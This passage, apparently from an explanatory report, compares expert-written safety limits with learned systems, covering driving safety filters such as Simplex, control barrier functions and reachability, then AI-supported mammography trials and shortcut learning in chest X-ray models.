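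Recordings of human driving also contain bad habits. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recorded traffic with Germany's rule on safe distances and found that drivers bent it by about 10 percent on average. According to Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, Tesla had to remove examples of drivers rolling through stop signs from its training data so that its network wouldn't copy them. Someone still had to decide that a car must stop at a stop sign. The two argue that this moved Tesla's hand-written rules from the driving software into the software that selects the data, where mistakes may be harder to find.

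Expert-written boundaries are compatible with machine learning. RSS does not restrict how a car chooses its actions, so a learned planner can work under it if something keeps the planner within the limit. Even the 2016 paper allowed engineers to train individual modules end to end. In 2023, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wrote that a single end-to-end network was neither necessary nor sufficient for self-driving, but they called learned networks crucial elements of self-driving systems. Most people who favour written limits rely on learning for perception, because nobody knows how to write a formula that finds a pedestrian in a picture.

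Mobileye has since extended learning well beyond perception. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms, in which RSS supplies safety principles that "don't need to be learned". The company also trains its planner by reinforcement learning in a simulation where many artificial road users react to one another. Shashua says in TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the company uses simulation because planning needs far more data than perception.

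Mobileye now uses targeted training data for rare cases. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) accept that more data, larger models and more computing power help, but they think this approach is too slow to reach extremely low error rates in rare, dangerous situations. They propose using an AI agent to search for failures and keeping that search separate from the work of fixing them. Mobileye's disagreement with Tesla has therefore narrowed. Both companies' systems learn to drive from data, but Mobileye does not let training set the minimum gap.

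### Brittle vision

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with autonomous systems, has a different objection to relying on data. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), she argues that learned vision is brittle, meaning that it can fail when conditions differ slightly from those it was trained on. People combine what they see with what they expect, so when snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver infers where the rest of it runs. In Cummings's account, a vision network works only from patterns in the image and has no expectations to fill the gap.

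Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples, such as stop signs half hidden by leaves. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because there is always another unusual condition, and a new sensor can require collecting data again.

Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote that AI should not run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight, but Waymo now carries passengers without a driver. Training on much larger and more varied data has made vision less brittle than she expected. Her argument still applies to the remaining unusual cases, because we can't predict how a network will handle the next strange stop sign from its good performance on a million ordinary ones.

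Cummings thinks hand-written rules are brittle, as learned networks are, and that combining the two won't fix the problem, because neither can exercise judgment in an uncertain situation. One of her examples is a crash between a driverless shuttle and a lorry that was backing up slowly. The lorry's driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done, but the shuttle had no rule for this and couldn't reverse.

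Written limits depend on what the sensors detect, so brittle vision is a serious problem for them. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that RSS assumes perception detects every road user perfectly. Cummings cites research showing that a vision system may not recognize a motorcycle lying on the ground after a crash. If the car doesn't detect the motorcycle at all, it will calculate a safe gap to whatever is beyond the motorcycle. The example also undermines Mobileye's assumption that dangerous vehicles are no harder to detect than others, because a motorcycle on its side may be harder to recognize and is most likely to be in the road.

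One response is to extend the engineers' methods to the learned parts. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with control theory, the mathematics engineers use to keep machines such as aircraft and chemical plants steady. Control engineers ask whether a system is stable, how strongly it reacts to a small change and how much disturbance it can withstand. The paper calls for general definitions of these properties that would also apply to systems learned from data, and leaves the detailed versions for particular kinds of AI to later work.

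Control engineering methods don't transfer easily to trained networks. Control engineers usually start from equations that describe the machine, such as those for a swinging pendulum, and can calculate what a small push will do. A trained network has no such explicit description, and it isn't clear what counts as a small change to a picture. A passing cloud alters nearly every pixel but shouldn't affect the car's driving, while a distant pedestrian who should affect it may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Ullrich and colleagues note that a more widely usable approach already exists, which is to restrict the AI system or hand over to a conventional one when the AI crosses a safety threshold. But they say this limits what the AI can do.

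## Learned controllers inside fixed limits

A third position builds on the idea of handing over to a conventional system at a safety threshold. Its supporters want controllers to learn from data how to act well, within limits that experts set on what must never happen. For example, a learned planner might choose when to change lanes and how gently to brake, while a safety filter keeps the car at least a written minimum distance from the vehicle ahead.

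This arrangement requires less of both experts and data. Experts don't have to describe good driving, which Dreyfus thought they couldn't do, and the learned planner doesn't have to achieve a failure rate of one in a billion by itself. But the filter has to recognize danger early enough to avoid it, and engineers have several methods for doing this.

### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but too complex to verify and the other slow but provably correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change them, and then confirms that they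 are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there is often no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the command goes ahead, and if not, the simple controller takes over. His real example is the Boeing 777, which has complex main flight control software but should stay within the range of conditions that a simpler backup can handle. The backup's design comes from the Boeing 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years.

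The switch to the simple controller has to happen well before the system breaks a limit. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can break no limit now and still make a later failure unavoidable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so no controller can prevent a crash if the car is one metre from a wall. A filter that checks ten times a second must switch at 11 metres or more, because the car travels another metre between checks.

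*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, describes a demonstration in which Sha's group let people upload their own control software, even with bugs, over the internet to balance a real pole in the laboratory. When an uploaded controller performed badly, the system took back control before the pole fell. The method doesn't depend on how the uploaded controller works, so the controller can be a neural network.

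Sha also gave a reason to make the backup simple and not just different. A common alternative is to have several teams write the same program and take a majority vote. Suppose one team with the full budget can write a program with a 90 percent chance of running without failure. In Sha's model, three teams with a third of the budget each would write programs with a 73 percent chance. The chance that a majority of the programs would work is only 82 percent, even if they failed independently.

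The same method can protect a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. The pilot flies freely until a collision is close, and the system then performs a predefined roll followed by a pull-up.

Later researchers have tried to fix two drawbacks of Simplex. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out that the simple controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. Their version can return control to a neural network, and it retrains the network to make it safer. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) makes the abrupt handover smoother by blending the two controllers' commands in changing proportions. However, a blend of two safe commands isn't always safe. For example, if one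 controller would steer left around a rock and the other would steer right, averaging their commands would steer the vehicle into the rock.

### Limits that tighten gradually

A control barrier function lets a filter correct a learned controller's commands gradually. Engineers write a formula, h, that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero.

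Suppose a car is d = 15 metres from a wall, travelling at v = 10 metres per second, and can brake at b = 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), or 10 metres. A natural choice for h is the room the car has to spare:

h = d − v²/(2b) = 15 − 10 = 5

The car's acceleration, a, determines how quickly that room disappears. The distance to the wall shrinks by v metres every second. The stopping distance grows by va/b metres every second, or shrinks if the car is braking and a is negative. Together these give:

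dh/dt = −v − va/b = −10 − 2a

A simple rule is dh/dt ≥ −h, so a car with 5 metres to spare may use them up no faster than 5 metres per second. Here −10 − 2a must be at least −5, so a can be at most −2.5. If the learned controller proposes an acceleration of 0, the filter replaces it with −2.5, the nearest permitted command. If the controller proposes −4, the filter passes it through unchanged. If h reached zero, the rule would become a ≤ −5, which is full braking.

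Engineers can adjust how early the filter acts by adding a constant k to the rule, which becomes dh/dt ≥ −kh. For a car travelling steadily at 10 metres per second, the filter starts to brake 30 metres from the wall if k is 0.5, 20 metres if k is 1, and 15 metres if k is 2. A larger k makes the braking later and harder. The car stops short of the wall in every case, provided the measurements and the value of b are right.

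Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, set out the general result that if every safe state has at least one available action that satisfies the rule, any reasonably smooth controller that follows the rule will keep the system safe, provided it starts out safe. In the car example, full braking always satisfies the rule because it shortens the stopping distance exactly as fast as the car approaches the wall. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof.

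### Working backwards from a crash

Finding a suitable barrier function h is easy for one car and one wall but hard for a robot in a crowded room. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023), in *Failing with Grace*, note that barrier functions can usually protect only a conservative subset of the safe states, so a filter may forbid safe actions. Reachability analysis can compute the exact set of safe states.

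The calculation starts with the states that count as failures, such as a car touching the wall while still moving. It then goes back a fraction of a second and adds every state from which all available actions lead to a failure. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. Every remaining state is safe, as long as a controller takes over at the edge and chooses the right action. For the car, the edge is the same line as before, h = 0. If wind or another driver could interfere, the calculation can assume the worst possible interference at every step.

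The work grows very quickly with the number of quantities. With 100 values each for distance and speed, there are 10,000 combinations to check. A simple model of a Segway has four quantities (position, speed, tilt and rate of tipping) and so 100 million combinations. A system with six has a trillion. *Safety with Agency* (2025) warns that safety filters can be hard to compute for systems with many quantities and complex dynamics.

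Engineers can avoid most of this work by checking a single backup manoeuvre. Before each command, the filter simulates the manoeuvre from the state the command would lead to, and blocks the command if the manoeuvre would fail. This makes the filter more cautious than necessary, because it blocks a command even when a different manoeuvre would have worked. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods of this kind.

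*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) also uses checks during operation, in this case to avoid having to prove the backup controller safe in advance, so even the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although they occasionally produced unsafe commands.

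### Limits during training

A reinforcement learning system learns from its mistakes, which is a problem when mistakes are dangerous. Its designers can subtract points for unsafe actions, but this only discourages them. If a delivery robot earns one point for hurrying and loses 1,000 for a collision, hurrying still raises its average score whenever it increases the chance of a collision by less than one in a thousand. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank such penalties as the weakest of three levels of safety, below limits that hold with a stated probability and limits that always hold.

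Shielding aims to enforce limits at all times. While the system is still learning, a shield removes unsafe actions from its choices or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A shielded robot can try any speed that leaves it room to stop. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues as an example of shielding.

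A shielded robot may never learn to avoid walls, because the shield always stops it before it hits one. If its designers remove the shield after training, the robot may drive into a wall. The designers can keep the shield permanently, or subtract points each time the shield intervenes so that the robot learns to stay away from the limit.

Engineers could instead try to prove that the trained network is safe without a filter. According to Vlantis and colleagues, existing guarantees of this kind require dense data close to the boundary of the safe states, which is hard to obtain. Their method drops that requirement but gives a weaker guarantee. The robot may cross the boundary, but only by an amount they can calculate in advance.

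### Checks in current cars

Several companies now build such checks into their driving systems. Waymo calls the layer that checks its planned paths a hard backstop, but unlike Sha's simple, proven backup, this layer uses AI, including reinforcement learning. Learning may help the layer recognize that a path will end in a collision, but engineers can't verify the layer as they could a short formula. It also adds less protection if it fails in the same situations as the driving software, which is more likely if both learned from the same recordings.

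*Compound AI* (General Motors, 2026) describes guardrails that act directly on planned paths to enforce physical limits, safety margins and the edges of the drivable area. The network also produces human-readable maps and tracks of other road users, which the guardrails can use. GM says that adding guardrails to a purely end-to-end network makes it safer, but that the network remains hard to understand and test and still needs a lot of data.

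NVIDIA pairs a classical driving system, whose safety is certified, with an end-to-end system that runs Alpamayo, a model designed to reason about unusual situations. According to *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review* (Nikkei Business, 2026), Matt Cragun of NVIDIA told an industry event in September 2026 that an arbitration layer evaluates the paths from both systems in real time and chooses between them. NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end system does the core driving while the classical one adds backup and guardrails. It also says that its guardrails are rule-based and deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result.

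Two complete plans give the car an alternative if one is unsafe. But choosing between two plausible paths takes more judgment than checking whether one path breaks a limit, and the car's behaviour may change abruptly when it switches between them. Kendall's objection to mixing learned and rule-based systems therefore applies more strongly to this design than to a filter that rarely acts. The industry seems to be moving towards mixed systems anyway. At the same event, a PwC consultant said most development now combines rules for safety limits with end-to-end AI for judging situations.

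### A guard tested in simulation

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested how much a few written rules can add to a trained driving network. Their guard, published in August 2026, adjusts the commands of TransFuser v6, a network that learned by imitation to drive from camera, lidar and radar data, without retraining it. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. Each rule sets one numerical limit on either the steering or the throttle and brake, and the guard outputs the command closest to the network's own that satisfies every limit.

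The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS, but it considers only objects near the network's planned path so that the car doesn't brake needlessly for parked cars at the kerb. The rule also uses radar to detect solid objects that the network doesn't recognize. In one test, the network accelerated towards a painted wall it had mistaken for open road, and the guard intervened.

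The researchers used Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one has familiar objects, while in the other their appearance and arrangement are changed. The Driving Score measures progress along the route, with deductions for violations.

| Result | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
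| Familiar routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving Score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Driving Score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |

The improvement on unfamiliar routes is 10.6 percentage points, a relative gain of 15 percent. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes, or from about 19 collisions to 9 over three runs of each route. Collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0 to 7.7 percent. Collisions with vehicles fell only from about 14 to 10, which could be chance. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also took the figures for the network alone from the benchmark's public leaderboard instead of rerunning it, so differences in set-up may explain part of the change. Even so, adding five rules without new training data seems to have prevented a substantial share of the collisions.

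### Wrong measurements and wrong physics

Every filter relies on a measurement of the current state and a model of what will happen next. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 10 metres per second, and the filter brakes fully when the sensor reads 10 metres to the wall. If the road is damp and the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared instead of the predicted 5, it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second (10 mph). If the car brakes as predicted but the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 metres, it hits the wall at the same speed.

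Brunke and colleagues stress that a safety guarantee can come only from its underlying assumptions. Their review assumes that a robot can measure its state directly, though with some noise. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says a filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds.

Engineers can design for the worst case within such bounds. In the barrier example, taking b as 4 and subtracting 2 metres from the measured distance reduces h from 5 to 0.5. The filter then requires braking at 3.8 metres per second squared instead of 2.5. The car is safe if either or both errors occur, but on a dry road with accurate sensors it brakes harder than it needs to.

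Data can also improve the filter's model. Taylor and colleagues tested a barrier function, h, on a simulated Segway, with a written limit on how far and how fast it could tip. The Segway broke the limit when they changed its mass and electrical properties by up to 15 percent without updating the model. They then ran ten experiments and trained small neural networks to estimate the error in the model's predictions of h. With this correction, the Segway stayed within the limit. Data from three runs on a real Segway also improved the filter.

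In this design, people set the limit and data corrects the physics model, which is a good way to combine the two. But the safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned correction. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the correction make the system less safe, and that a new controller can take the system into states where the correction is inaccurate.

A filter for driving also depends on perception. On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, a rule-based planner that received exact information from the simulator completed 95.3 percent cleanly, compared with 81.3 percent for the network with the guard. Better perception would probably prevent many of the remaining failures, but it isn't enough on its own, because PlanT 2.0, a learned planner with similar access to the simulator's information, completed only 58.0 percent.

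### When no safe action is left

Sometimes a filter has no safe command available. In one Fail2Drive run, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane and no permitted command remained, so the guard stopped the car. The benchmark counted this as a timeout, not a collision, but on a real road a car that stops partway into the oncoming lane is still in danger. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their guard can't produce a safe path that the planner never proposed.

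Barrier functions avoid this problem in theory, because a valid one always leaves at least one permitted action. But engineers often write a separate limit for each hazard, and these can conflict, for example when a lorry is following closely.

One solution is to give the filter more paths to choose from. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) generates variations of an end-to-end planner's preferred path with slightly different speeds, headings and positions. It adds the planner's second and third choices, scores all of the paths for safety and picks the best. Sural and Rajkumar also trained the planner with extra penalties for unsafe paths.

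Together these changes cut catastrophic failures from 653 to 340 in a benchmark of 12,146 scenes. A catastrophic failure means colliding, leaving the drivable area or going in the wrong direction. Departures from the drivable area fell the most, from 448 to 154. The remaining failure rate of 2.8 percent doesn't apply to ordinary driving, because the benchmark contains many complex urban scenes. But it does show that picking the safest available path isn't always enough, since all of the paths may be unsafe.

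Backup-based filters are stricter because they secure an escape before the car needs one, which prevents many situations where no safe action remains. Their simulations still have to predict what other road users will do, and a driver who swerves without warning can block the escape. *Physical AI* adds that a filter needs a fallback for when its own calculation fails.

### Braking for nothing

A cautious filter will sometimes interfere with good driving. The guard slightly reduced the share of familiar Fail2Drive routes that the car completed cleanly. On Bench2Drive, another simulated benchmark with situations that the network's training had covered well, the guard raised the share of failed routes from 1.0 to 5.2 percent. On Fail2Drive, the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent, and the car ran out of time more often.

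Patiño Idarraga and colleagues blame the scoring, since the Driving Score penalizes both a stalled car and a collision. They are right that a delay is much better than a crash, but unfamiliar hazards are rare on real roads, so the guard would only slow the car down nearly all of the time. Whether the guard would make driving safer overall depends on how many crashes it prevents and how many its unnecessary stops cause, and these benchmarks aren't enough to determine that.

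Better filters should interfere less. Reachability analysis permits every safe action, at least for systems simple enough to compute. According to Foo, a simple controller can generally keep a system stable over a wider range of conditions than a complex one. If so, Simplex rarely switches controllers during normal operation. This argument is more convincing for an airliner in steady flight than for a racing car at the limit of its grip. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) says that safety at the physical limits often requires a trade-off between performance and caution.

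The learned controller can also adapt to the filter. *Safety with Agency* describes planners that predict when a filter will intervene and choose their actions accordingly. Such a planner could start braking gently 25 metres from the wall, so the filter never has to intervene.

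## Sensing and image analysis, where more data has worked

Even engineers who want written limits on braking usually leave pedestrian detection to a trained network, because hand-designed methods have a poor record. Before deep learning, according to the National Academies committee, computer vision relied on features that people designed by hand. To build a program that recognized cats, an engineer had to decide which measurements of a picture mattered, such as the direction of its edges, and write code to compute them. The model learned only how to combine these measurements. If they were the same for a cat and a cushion, no number of labelled pictures could help the model tell the two apart.

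A deep network learns the measurements as well. Its early layers typically pick out edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into parts and then whole objects. The best-known test is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with what they contain. The committee reports that the error rate on ImageNet fell from 26 percent with traditional methods to under 3 percent with deep learning. Networks and computing power also grew over those years, so larger datasets don't account for all of the improvement.

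Breast screening went through a similar change. In the early 2000s, clinics adopted programs that used hand-designed features to mark suspicious areas on mammograms (X-rays of the breast). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these programs produced many false marks. In a large analysis of everyday practice, they did not improve the accuracy of screening and made it worse on some measures. Programs that learn their own features have done much better, and breast screening now offers some of the best trial evidence for learned boundaries. This boundary separates mammograms that need a closer look from those that don't, although people still choose how suspicious a mammogram must be before a clinic recalls the woman.

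### A trial of 106,000 women

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

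In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the trial's earlier results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, an increase of 29 percent. Radiologists also did 44 percent less reading.

A higher detection rate can mislead, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill. A stricter test is to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, and which tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, counted them over two years.

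| Final MASAI results | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent, and they narrowly succeeded. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The best single estimate is the 12 percent reduction that ecancer reports, but it could easily be due to chance. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present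 these counts only descriptively.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so without AI, most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

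MASAI also tested a single AI system in one country, on one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. Still, its result is strong evidence that a learned boundary can replace a large part of expert reading without a clear loss of safety.

### Other imaging trials

Ciurescu and colleagues compare MASAI with three other large studies, in which AI had different roles.

| Study | Role of the AI system | Change in cancers found |
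|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (randomized) | Decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and marked suspicious areas | +29% |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden (both methods on the same women) | Replaced one of two radiologists | +4% |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea (prospective) | Supported a single radiologist | +14% |
| PRAIM, Germany (prospective, 463,094 women) | Supported radiologists who chose to use it | +18% |

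They advise against averaging these figures, because supporting one radiologist and replacing one of two are different interventions. In PRAIM, the radiologists who chose to use AI may also have differed from those who didn't. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI system working without any radiologist found about 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists did, a difference small enough to meet the trial's standard.

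MASAI's 29 percent may be at the high end. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings and found that reading with AI detected about as many cancers as double reading. That is still useful if one radiologist with AI can match two without it, which Britain's health service is now testing. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a study, launched in November 2026, that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, with a specialist still looking at every scan.

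Sánchez also reviews trials outside breast screening. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, software that marked growths on live colonoscopy video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer, and most of the gain in the first trial came from small growths. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, a system that worked without a specialist detected 87.2 percent of cases of diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of the people without it.

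### Why these tasks suit learning

Screening programmes store many scans, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up eventually shows which women had cancer. This gives developers better labels than the scan reader's opinion. No similar test can show whether a 1.3-second gap between two cars was safe on a day when nothing happened.

The link between image and label is also fairly stable. A tumour absorbs X-rays in much the same way in Sweden and Germany, and its appearance doesn't change when a computer reads the scans. Even Cummings, who considers learned vision brittle, expects machine learning to perform well on routine perceptual tasks when uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable.

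A wrong reading doesn't alter the next woman's mammogram either, so researchers can fairly test new software on years of stored scans.

Finally, a person can check the result in most of these systems. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy partly because it points to a spot that the doctor can quickly inspect. By contrast, checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. In a randomized trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Their scores did not differ measurably (76 percent with it, 74 percent without), while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

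Radiologists who check an AI system's answers can be misled by its errors, though. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. In a smaller study of cancers that an AI system had missed, ten British readers found a median of 71 percent unaided, but only 39 percent when they used the system. Both studies included far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so they don't measure the harm in practice, but they suggest that a reader who has seen the AI system's answer is a much less independent backup than a second radiologist.

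The standard for success is also lower here than in aviation. Screening with AI in the MASAI trial missed about one cancer in five, which was a good result because two radiologists without AI missed about one in four. The imaging trials show that learned boundaries can match or beat experts on average.

### When the picture lacks the answer

Developers keep retraining these systems, so researchers can look for the effect of more data. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same commercial program on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. MASAI used the older version. The developer trained the newer one on more data, from more clinics and types of machine, but also changed the network's design.

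The newer version of the program gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent with the older version. Among the 200 interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5 percent with the newer version and 45.0 percent with the older one.

Larsen and colleagues suspect a limit to what a mammogram can show. Some interval cancers grow after the scan, and others leave no visible sign on it. More training data won't help a program find a cancer if the scan contains no information about it. The training labels could also play a part. If most of the added cancers were ones that radiologists had spotted, the newer version would mainly have learned to spot the same kinds. The study can't separate these explanations, or the effect of the extra data from that of the new design. It shows that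 an update can improve a program on cancers that people already find without improving it on those they miss.

### A network that recognized the hospital

Extra data can even make a model look better than it is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested the networks on new X-rays from those two institutions and on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

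They graded the networks by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The combined score was high largely because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than the other. About 34 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed it, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

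Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from both institutions. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place at the edge of the image, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Such a clue is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

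Ten times as many X-rays from the same two hospitals would have contained the same link between hospital and pneumonia. To show that this link was the problem, Zech and colleagues drew training sets of 20,000 patients each and varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
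| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the model's score rose at the two training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Balancing the data made the hospital useless as a predictor, and the score at the training hospitals became a good guide to performance elsewhere. The Indiana figures are rough because that dataset had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

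The network trained on all the data from both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana (0.815) as the networks trained on data from one hospital (0.725 and 0.756), so pooling data from several hospitals isn't a mistake in itself. The danger is that a buyer in Indiana would have expected it to score 0.931.

Balancing also works only for clues that somebody has noticed. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly. Zech and colleagues learned that the scanners differed only after looking through the images by hand.

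### What later studies found

Shortcuts reappeared when researchers rushed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* (2023), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that such systems relied on confounding clues, so they looked accurate but failed at new hospitals. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), researchers tried to remove the clues by avoiding large age differences between the groups and cropping each picture to the lungs, but their networks still detected signs of where the picture came from. If a hospital X-rays all its COVID-19 patients on one machine, a network can identify them by that machine's image quality. The paper recommends training on raw images from many sources.

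In breast screening, the current concern is how widely accuracy varies. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI systems working alone, with 1.2 million examinations. The average AUC was 0.89, but they calculated that the AUC in a new screening programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. They found no improvement between 2019 and 2025. Since the studies tested different programs on different women, this doesn't prove that the technology stood still, and shortcuts are only one possible reason for the spread in accuracy. The spread is still a good reason to test a program locally before relying on it.

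Some developers still skip that step. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false.

### The asthma rule

Testing a network at a new hospital won't expose a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could then score well wherever most patients have already been treated, but miss untreated patients in the emergency room.

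The best-known case of this kind involves patient records rather than images. In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana, now at Microsoft Research, worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could have used such a model to decide whom to admit. A neural network was the most accurate, but a less accurate model produced rules that people could read. One of these rules, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

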